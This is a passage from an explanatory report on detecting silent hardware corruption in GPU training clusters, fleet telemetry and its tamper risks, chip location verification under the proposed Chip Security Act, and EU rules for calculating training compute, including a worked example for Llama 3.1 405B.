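| Salpekar and colleagues, 2026 | About 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions, traced to seven servers | About 1.5 million |
| Lei and colleagues, 2026 | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs | 1.9 million |

The last column is GPU-hours divided by events. For Salpekar and colleagues, it relies on their overall interruption rate because they don't give the job's total GPU-hours.

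The three GPU rates are similar partly by coincidence, since they cover different kinds of errors. The Llama 3 figure includes only corruption that stopped the job, while the newer Meta figure also includes other numerical errors. At ByteDance, only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so counting only those would have given a rate of one per 12 million GPU-hours.

At ByteDance's overall rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and one on 100,000 GPUs every 19 hours. The rate should fall as the operator removes defective GPUs. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because AEGIS checked only a sample of some calculations, and other tests found one defective GPU that it had missed.

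### Repeating the work

The most direct check is to run every calculation on two chips and compare the answers. This needs about twice the hardware, so operators usually repeat work only when something looks wrong.

Repeating a computation is a useful check only if healthy chips give exactly the same answer each time, and by default they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add numbers in whatever order the numbers become available, and NCCL can change the order when a network card fails. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, moving a job to a smaller group of healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

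Deterministic training prevents these differences by fixing the random choices, the order of additions and the pattern of communication. ByteDance found that it changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Meta runs its version as a test on one server at a time, with some optimisations of the attention calculation turned off. The test compares checkpoints from repeated runs to find servers that occasionally give a different result.

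Even with exact repeats, an operator must still find one bad machine among thousands. Wan and colleagues at ByteDance group the machines twice, first by the rows of a grid and then by its columns, and run the same small job in each group. The faulty machine is where the failing row and column cross. This works well for frequent faults. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a fault that appears in 1% of repeats would use 2.9% of the computing needed for a full training run. Finding one that appears in 0.01% of repeats would use almost three times as much computing as the full run.

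Their own system, SDCHunter, repeats the real job from its last checkpoint. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data, and compares hashes of the results that GPUs pass to the next stage of the model. This slows the repeated run by about 4%. Once the hashes show which group of machines is faulty, the job resumes without that group, usually within an hour. Engineers then compare the group's calculations with those of a healthy group until they find the first wrong result and the GPU that produced it. Checking every calculation this way would make the whole cluster about eight times slower, so they check only the suspect group. The extra checks can also change the timing enough to make a fault appear less often.

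SDCHunter found 91% of artificial faults. In its production test, it found all the confirmed defective GPUs, but that result doesn't cover defects that nobody confirmed. Some of the GPUs gave a wrong result in only one of every 100 million repeats, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain how a search of fewer than 100 training steps would reliably catch those.

Google used to need many hours to find a machine with silent corruption, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Its system now immediately repeats any step with suspicious metrics and compares checksums from each chip. Like SDCHunter, it depends on a warning sign, and errors in queries and keys may not produce one.

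### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. To check the product of matrices *A* and *B*, the program adds up each row of the answer. It then calculates the same totals another way, by adding up the rows of *B* first and multiplying *A* by the result:

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, and multiplying by it adds up each row. For example:

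$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the answer add up to 41 and 93. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by those totals also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty circuit had produced 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42, and the mismatch would reveal an error in that row. For large matrices, this check takes far less arithmetic than repeating the full multiplication.

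Rounding makes the method harder to use because the two totals rarely match exactly in 16-bit arithmetic, and the differences can hide a real error. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) adds that most training multiplies matrices with the chip maker's closed software, which operators can't modify to add checksums.

AEGIS reduces the rounding problem by using the 32-bit running totals that tensor cores keep before they round the answer to 16 bits. In tests, checksums of the rounded answers reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS repeats that part of the calculation during time the GPU would otherwise spend waiting.

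AEGIS also uses the recomputation that many training programs already do to save memory. It compares fingerprints of the first and second results, which should be identical. The comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. Both calculations usually run on the same GPU, so a defect that gave the same wrong answer twice would go undetected. The defects at ByteDance were intermittent enough for the comparison to work.

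AEGIS slowed training by up to 2.6% with every check on. ByteDance reduced this to 0.86% by applying checksums to only a sample of calculations. In a 10,000-GPU job, a 0.86% slowdown is equivalent to losing the work of 86 GPUs. The training program for LongCat-Flash, a large Chinese language model, also uses idle time for such checks, according to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025).

### Testing machines between jobs

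Operators can also look for defects when machines aren't training. Google runs scanners on idle machines. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance. It also runs tests lasting a few milliseconds to a few seconds alongside normal work, and these cover the fleet in days. Google's Ironwood TPU has a test engine built into its matrix unit. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), the engine runs during manufacturing and before the chip enters service.

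These tests don't slow a training job, but they can miss defects that appear only with particular inputs. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU with a known defect, and only one run went wrong. The chip maker's tests, which take hours, found two of eight defective machines, while AEGIS found all eight over ten training runs on each. This comparison puts the maker's tests at a disadvantage, because all eight machines had already passed stress tests before entering service. Zheng and colleagues found that standard tools caught 20% to 40% of their defective GPUs.

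Passing a test after a reboot is especially weak evidence that a GPU is healthy. One of ByteDance's GPUs passed every test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

### A log of which chip did which work

Salpekar and colleagues describe a 2-trillion-parameter model in which 32 neighbouring parameters suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers found the faulty server by looking up which machine was responsible for that part of the model.

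An ordinary telemetry record might have shown that 32,000 GPUs were working on the job "train-0417", but not which of them held those 32 parameters. The assignment can also change when a job restarts with a replacement server, so engineers who use today's list to trace last week's error could investigate a healthy machine. The log therefore needs each GPU's unique identifier, its position in the job, the part of the model and data it handled, and the first and last training steps of that assignment.

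The same log helps an operator decide which checkpoints to trust. If a defective GPU joined at step 40,000, a checkpoint from step 39,000 contains none of that GPU's errors. Without the log, the operator might have to go back to a much earlier checkpoint.

Corruption can also look like a software bug. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU miscalculated how to distribute tokens within a model, and the program later crashed with an error about mismatched sizes, although the code at that line was correct. In another case, engineers ran a job ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in at least six runs, at different steps. An ordinary bug would usually have appeared at the same step each time. Salpekar and colleagues report that investigating such problems took several hours to several days.

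### Different answers from healthy chips

Two healthy chips of different models can give different answers to the same calculation. They may divide a matrix into blocks of different sizes and so add numbers in a different order, or their compilers may choose different levels of precision. A small mismatch between an H100 and a TPU is therefore not evidence of a defect. An operator looking for defects should compare identical chips running identical software. An outsider who re-runs part of a job on other hardware faces the same problem.

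Most of these differences are harmless, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes some harmful ones. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and AWS Trainium chips. In August and early September, three software bugs made some of Claude's answers worse.

The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

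The other two bugs affected only TPU servers. One was a configuration error on 25 August that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, a few people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third bug began with a difference in precision. Claude calculated the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit numbers (BF16), but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32-bit because the chip handles those faster. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.3004 and 0.3001. Both round to the same number in BF16 but can remain distinct in a 32-bit operation. Two parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely token from the choices.

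Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate compiler bug. The bug made a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and models. Whether the errors appeared also depended on what ran before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

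Hardware records could have helped if Anthropic had connected them to individual requests. A log of each request's length and server type would have been enough to reveal the first bug without engineers reading conversations, which Anthropic's privacy rules restricted. For the other two bugs, a log of the chip type and software version behind each answer could have shown that complaints were disproportionately about answers from TPU servers after the late-August changes. But the log would have needed an accompanying measure of answer quality, and Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

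Temperature, power and error counters would not have shown the problem, because no chip was broken. Attestation would also have passed, because it checks a chip's firmware, not the compiled program it runs. Repeating a request on a second TPU could have given the same wrong answer, because both chips would have run the same faulty program.

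## Collecting records across a fleet, and checking where chips are

Anthropic's engineers needed a log that connected each of Claude's answers with the chip that produced it, so that they could trace the bad ones. Building such a log for thousands of machines takes a chain of programs, and the operator controls nearly all of them. A government that wants to use the same records to verify that a chip is still in Malaysia, and hasn't been moved to China, therefore has to consider how the operator could tamper with them.

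### From sensor to archive

The 66 °C in the earlier sample record passes through several programs before an engineer sees it. The driver reads the number from the GPU. An agent, a small program that runs continuously on the host, gets it from the driver through NVML or DCGM. An exporter then publishes the latest value, with the GPU's identifier, on a simple web page inside the data centre. A central server fetches that page from every host at fixed intervals and saves the values in a time-series database, which is designed to store long series of timestamped numbers. Many operators use an open-source database called Prometheus.

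The database also runs alert rules. A typical rule messages the engineer on duty when a GPU has stayed above 85 °C for five minutes. That rule can't detect a GPU that has stopped reporting, so operators need a separate alert for missing readings, which were the clearest sign of trouble in the Göttingen failures.

Each program in the chain handles readings at its own interval. NVIDIA's exporter for DCGM takes a reading every 30 seconds by default and Prometheus collects the latest one once a minute, so half the readings never reach the database. Prometheus also normally stamps a reading with the time of collection, so a temperature can be up to 30 seconds older than its timestamp.

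Storage is rarely a reason to sample this slowly. If an operator records 50 values from each of 10,000 GPUs every ten seconds, that makes 4.3 billion values a day. Prometheus compresses each to one or two bytes, so a day's values fit in less than 10 gigabytes. Fast sampling takes much more space. Sheinberg and colleagues took ten readings a second and recorded 1.5 gigabytes per server per day. At that rate, the same cluster's 1,250 servers would fill almost 2 terabytes a day.

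Timestamps from different servers are comparable only if their clocks agree. A stalled exchange can spread across a cluster in a few hundred milliseconds, so if the first server to stop has a clock that is half a second fast, the log can make a healthy server look like the first to stop. The Network Time Protocol, which most servers use to correct their clocks, usually keeps machines in one data centre within a few milliseconds of each other, which is close enough to show the order in which they stalled. The operator should still log each clock's error, because readings from a server with a wrong clock look normal.

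On Kubernetes, the exporter can link readings to jobs by querying the host for the container (a packaged program) that has each GPU and adding the container's name to the reading. On other clusters, operators often match readings to jobs afterwards, using the scheduler's start and end times. Neither method works well for very short jobs, which can start and finish between two readings. When two programs share a GPU, they share one power reading, so the operator can only estimate how much power each one used.

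Prometheus deletes readings after 15 days unless the operator changes the setting. Many operators archive older data as hourly averages, which are fine for planning but too coarse to show a ten-minute outage. An export audit may come a year or more after a sale. The most useful record for that audit is a list of which GPU was in which server, with a new line for every change. It is also one of the smallest records. Even if all 10,000 GPUs moved twice a year, the list would grow by only 20,000 lines a year.

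### What the readings reveal about customers

A cloud provider's telemetry shows how many GPUs each customer uses, when a large job began, and how often it crashed. A rival AI developer could use it to learn that a big training run had just ended. Container names can also reveal the project or customer, since engineers often choose descriptive names.

The problem grows when the readings leave the operator. NVIDIA sells to cloud providers that compete with one another, and a monitoring service run by NVIDIA holds information on the size and utilisation of each one's fleet. NVIDIA says that its Fleet Intelligence agent collects only data about machines and their condition, and the service doesn't depend on any particular scheduler, so it probably receives less information about individual jobs than the operator has. NVIDIA also gathers anonymous fault data from all its users to develop failure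 predictions. This data may still identify a company if it is the only one in its country with 20,000 of the newest GPUs.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026, combines attestation and telemetry in one free service. The operator installs an agent on each GPU server. The agent reads the GPUs with DCGM and GPUd, an open-source health-monitoring program, and sends the results to a service that NVIDIA hosts. The results cover the host, GPUs, NVLink connections and network. The operator sees them on a dashboard that groups servers enrolled at the same site into "compute zones". The operator can also set up email or Slack alerts for conditions such as low utilisation.

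The agent has read-only access, so it can't change settings on the host. Operators can inspect its public source code or write a sample of its output to a local file to see what it would send.

For the daily integrity check, the agent sends the GPU's signed report to NVIDIA's attestation service. NVIDIA supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can also sign reports, but Fleet Intelligence gives their owners telemetry without the signed check. NVIDIA doesn't explain why. The gap matters for export enforcement because the H100 is still a powerful training chip, and its identity is much easier to fake without a signature.

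### How an operator could falsify the readings

The utilisation and power readings are unsigned, so a server could correctly prove to a verifier that a GPU is a genuine B200 and, on the same day, falsely report that it was idle. The signature on the GPU's identity might make the false reading more believable.

An administrator can interfere at almost every stage. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. The administrator could modify the driver to return false values, or edit the agent's public code to report 20% when the real figure is 95%. Keeping the code secret would only slow this down, since an operator can also alter a closed program on its own machine. Encrypting the connection to NVIDIA doesn't help either, because the operator controls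 the computer that encrypts the data.

A verifier could look for inconsistent readings, such as low utilisation with high power and a rising temperature. That would catch careless forgeries, but a forger could still record a week of real readings from an idle GPU and resend them later with new timestamps. The power, temperature and clock speed would then all be consistent.

Sending nothing is even easier, because a deliberate gap in the log can look the same as one caused by a reboot or a network fault.

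### What would close the gap

The most direct remedy is for the GPU to sign its counters as well as its firmware hashes. Running totals would be better than momentary readings, because the difference between two signed totals covers all the time between them. Suppose a 1,000-watt GPU signed its total energy use once a day, and the total rose by 20 kilowatt-hours. Its average power would have been 833 watts, so it can't have been idle, even if the operator's log showed no activity.

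A sealed log would protect individual readings. For each new reading *r*, the GPU would compute

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins the previous hash to the new reading. The GPU would sign the latest hash. If somebody later changed reading 500, hash 500 would change and so would every hash after it, and the last one would no longer match the signature. The host could store the readings themselves, since the GPU would need to keep only the latest hash and a count of entries. The operator could still delete the whole log, but couldn't quietly edit it.

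No GPU on the market seems to have either feature. Monfared and colleagues write that commercial GPUs lack tamper-evident usage monitoring and that even the H100 has no sealed logging. NVIDIA's list of signed claims for its newer chips includes no usage counters. The table compares these remedies with some that need no change to the GPU.

| Remedy | What it makes difficult | What remains possible | Available now? |
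|---|---|---|---|
| Signed counters | Forging totals on the host | Tampering with the sensor, or refusing to report | No |
| Sealed log | Editing old readings | Tampering with the sensor, or deleting the whole log | No |
| Monitoring software in an attested virtual machine | Modifying the driver or the agent | Physical attacks on the host processor | In parts, but confidential mode turns off detailed GPU counters |
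| Outside power meter | Reporting that a busy server was idle | Hiding which chip or job used the power | Yes, but the verifier has to install and guard it |
| Timed calculations | Hiding that a GPU is busy | Passing the work to another GPU | Only in research |

Monfared and colleagues developed the timed calculations for verifiers that trust neither the host nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a task that depends on a new random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and times the response. If an idle GPU needs ten seconds and this one takes twenty, another program was probably using about half of it.

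One of their tasks is a series of large matrix multiplications, which keep the tensor cores busy as AI training does. Multiplying two matrices of 32,768 rows and columns takes about 70 trillion operations. The verifier can check the answer by comparing random combinations of its rows and columns, much like the checksums that detect faulty circuits. This takes roughly 11,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication, so a modest computer can test a very fast GPU. In another task, which tests memory, the GPU hashes a large block of data. Hashing is much faster if the data fits in the GPU's own memory than if the GPU has to fetch it from the host. A slow answer suggests that something else, perhaps a model, is taking up the space.

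The verifier repeats the test at random moments and compares the average time taken with a limit. A GPU can't do paid work while it solves the puzzles, and the tests use a lot of power. An operator could also use a spare GPU of the same model to solve the puzzles in place of the busy one. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proof.

### From optional to required

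When NVIDIA first described the service in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. NVIDIA wrote in the same announcement that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. An agent on the host is consistent with that statement, because software that the customer can remove does the tracking.

NVIDIA moved towards requiring the service in November 2026. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for all "neocloud" providers (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry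 and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA also said that it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and apply the department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls the programme a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

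According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA didn't specify a start date, the chip models or a penalty for providers that refuse. It also didn't say whether BIS would receive data outside audits. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but nobody outside NVIDIA knows how many of them are Hopper chips without signed checks.

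For comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of tracking, gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024. Smugglers have no reason to install an agent, so the requirement would detect smuggling mostly when a chip that NVIDIA sold to a neocloud stops reporting or never starts.

A GPU that stops reporting may have been smuggled away, or it may have broken. Meta's failure counts from training Llama 3 imply about one GPU or HBM fault per 97,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 25 such faults a day, and some of those GPUs would stop reporting until somebody repaired or replaced them. A smuggler could claim that a missing GPU had broken, so whoever checks the records would want to see the returned part, or at least the manufacturer's record of receiving it.

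### Estimating location from signal delay

The simplest ways to locate a chip are to ask its operator or look up its host's internet address. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed the Chip Security Act in its original form, points out that operators can easily falsify both the reported location and the address. A host can send its traffic through a computer in another country, and the visible address will then belong to that country.

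Signal delay is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a message to a GPU and times the answer, then

$$\text{distance} \le \frac{\text{round-trip time} - \text{time the GPU takes to answer}}{2} \times 200\ \text{km per millisecond}$$

Suppose a neocloud claims that a GPU is in Singapore. If the GPU answers a server there in 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. A GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. (A cautious verifier would use 300 kilometres per millisecond instead of 200, since radio signals travel through air faster than light does through fibre.)

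An operator can delay a chip's answer but cannot make it arrive earlier, so a fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays. The verifier should repeat the test many times and use the fastest answer. It also needs trusted servers close to where the chips are supposed to be.

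The timed answer must be one that only that GPU could give. Otherwise, a computer in Singapore could answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. If the GPU has to sign a random number from the verifier, the message must travel to Shenzhen and back, and the verifier can estimate the distance from the delay. But signing also takes time, and if that time varies unpredictably by 1 millisecond, the distance estimate can be wrong by 100 kilometres.

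Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal in fibre covers that distance in both directions in about a third of a millisecond, so an unexplained delay that short is enough to cause a 20-mile error. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish two nearby data centres, or Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru just across the strait. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be.

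NVIDIA doesn't explain in its announcements how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. The compute zones on its dashboard depend on where customers enrol their servers, and enrolment by itself would be only the operator's own claim about location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the tool can indicate which country a chip is in. It adds that NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

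Even a chip's exact location doesn't identify its user. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that could be part of Google's cloud or belong to a Chinese shell company training an AI model.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill to make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. By 9 December, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the House had included it in its final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass that bill within days. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to its inclusion. Support grew after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced senators' questions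 about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China.

The terms below come from the text that Huizenga offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Lawmakers may have changed details since then. The text would require every covered chip that a company exports, or moves within or between foreign countries, to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted it. The Commerce Department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. They include:

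- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- location checks based on signal delay

The "attestations" in the bill are statements by companies, not signatures from a chip. A US company that makes an attestation must show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

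| Time limit | What the Commerce Department does | Latest date if the bill becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on possible mechanisms and their costs | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publishes proposed rules | September 2027 |
| One year | Issues final rules and requires a mechanism for exported chips | December 2027 |
| Two years | Assesses possible improvements | December 2028 |
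| Two years after that assessment | May require the improved mechanisms | December 2030 |

Several of these terms are weaker than in earlier versions. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the one-year limit was 180 days in the original bill. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, also required the department to make companies report failed checks and signs of tampering. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" this requirement. If the rule omits it, a company might not have to tell anyone that its chips had stopped responding.

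The June text applies only to chips for AI data centres, and not to chips inside the United States. It doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware. The department may choose to keep a register of each exported chip's location and user. If the requirements unduly burden US competitiveness and other conditions are met, the department may waive them after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

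The government's role would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate of the March version, estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, costing $12 million up to 2031. Their listed tasks are writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. The list doesn't include visits to data centres, so companies would presumably do most of the checking.

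Audits could still work well with little staff time if inspectors chose chips at random. If 500 of a company's 10,000 GPUs are missing, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one missing GPU is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

With only ten missing, the chance falls to about 10%. The inspector could send each sampled GPU a random number to sign, which would show that the chip in the rack was the one NVIDIA shipped and not an older chip with a new label. Rehman objects that the bill requires audits to be "periodic" but not random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before inspectors arrived. Advance warning helps a company hide chips it shouldn't have, but it helps much less in hiding the absence of chips that are already in China. The company would have to bring them back or borrow replacements, and borrowed GPUs would have the wrong identifiers.

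### The arguments over the bill

Supporters argue that location checks would allow more exports, because officials who can't detect smuggling must either restrict sales to whole regions or accept that some chips will end up in China. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) likewise suggests that better detection could lead to larger and faster shipments to partner countries. This is plausible but not guaranteed. The bill's June text would only have the Commerce Department recommend any ways of loosening the controls, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to increase the number of refused licences.

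The semiconductor industry mainly disputes that the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

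Trade associations also wanted the technology tested at global scale before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that this was a catch-22, and that working prototypes already ran on H100s. NVIDIA's requirement for neoclouds has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. But a prototype or a voluntary service mostly shows that the method works when the operator cooperates. It is much weaker evidence about the kind of operator the law is meant for, one with a strong reason to cheat and a month alone with the server.

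The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected to the 2025 version for a different reason, which was that a tracking feature could make chips less secure. Hackers might use it to locate sensitive American and allied computers, or to disable them. The center also feared that extra components would slow the chips and drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. The June text addresses some of these concerns, since it doesn't call for new hardware or a kill switch and exempts chips in the United States. Software that reports from allied data centres would still be a target for hackers, although those servers already send a lot of telemetry over their operators' networks.

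Foster wants to go further and require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. He told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to introduce licensing legislation in 2027. A licence requirement would deal with smugglers who never install an agent, because their unlicensed chips wouldn't work. It would also give somebody the power to switch off other people's chips, which the bill's critics fear.

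## Calculating the compute a job used

Some rules depend on how much computing chips do, rather than where they are or who runs them. The EU places extra duties on the developer of any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a US export rule from November 2026 depends on how much computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies. No counter on a GPU adds up the FLOP that went into a model, so developers and auditors have to calculate the total from other records.

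### Two formulas

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission describes two ways to calculate training compute. The first starts from hardware records:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the time in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak FLOP/s and *U* is the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the job, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

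One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s. If each GPU has a peak of 300 teraFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 300 trillion × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The second formula starts from the model:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the same as in the formula for MFU. Training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

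The first formula uses GPU-hours from the operator's scheduler, and the second uses parameters and tokens from the training program. Agreement between their totals can therefore be a useful check, but only if the utilisation figure has its own source. MFU is itself calculated from 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer who uses MFU for *U* will get the same total from both formulas. An auditor who wants two independent totals needs a utilisation figure from the chip's tensor counters.

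The Commission calls *U* the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" but doesn't specify which measurement it means. Using NVML's utilisation figure could greatly overstate the compute used, because it can be close to 100% on a GPU that does little arithmetic.

### What developers have to count and document

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer has to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines also use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model generating language, images or video is general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

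Developers should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they should keep monitoring the total, including any later training of the same model.

A developer may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It should document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainties. The notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain any approximations. With a 30% margin, the true total behind a reported 2.3 × 10²⁵ could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵, so the second digit adds little information.

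For the 10²⁵ threshold, the general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning after the main run. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out the following:

- tests of the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- artificial data that is publicly available
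- training the separate models that score the main model's answers
- recomputation to save memory
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from

The last exclusion could matter a lot, because a small model that learns from a very large one may be more capable than would be expected from its own compute total.

These exclusions also make hardware records harder to use. A cluster's total GPU-hours include failed experiments and tests, and only the job labels, which the operator writes, separate them from the training that counts. Tensor counters have a similar problem because they include recomputation.

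### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is old, but it is one of the few large models with public figures for both formulas. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, a set of notes on the model, gives 15.6 trillion training tokens. The second formula agrees with Meta's budget:

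$$6 \times 405 \text{ billion} \times 15.6 \text{ trillion} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Meta's description of the model, which appears on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. That is equivalent to 16,384 GPUs for 78 days. Dividing the compute by what the GPUs could have done at their 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s gives the average utilisation:

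$$\frac{3.79 \times 10^{25}}{30.84 \text{ million} \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 34.5\%$$

Meta reported an MFU of 38–43%. Part of the gap probably comes from attention, which the simple formula leaves out. The extra arithmetic, as a share of the rest, is roughly the text's length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). Most of Llama's training used texts of 8,192 tokens, and its width is 16,384, so attention adds about 4%. NVIDIA's count for this model is about 9% above the simple formula, apparently because it includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use. Adding 4–9% to the arithmetic count raises the average utilisation to 36–38%.

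The rest of the gap is probably lost time. MFU describes a job that is running steadily, whereas Meta defines its GPU-hours as the total GPU time that training required. In a passage Willison quotes, Meta's paper describes tens of thousands of GPUs waiting together while the job saves a checkpoint, starts or stops. The job also lost time to its many interruptions. If the job averaged 41% MFU while running, 8–12% of the GPU-hours produced no lasting progress. The GPU-hours may also include fine-tuning, but the 15.6 trillion tokens do not.

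The Commission's test for when attention is small enough to ignore seems to contain a mistake. A footnote in the guidelines compares a twelfth of the text's length with the model's number of parameters, but it should use the model's width instead. A model with a billion parameters would pass this test even with texts of a billion tokens. In Llama's last stage of training, with texts of 131,072 tokens, attention could add as much as about 67% to the compute.

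### Smaller and newer models

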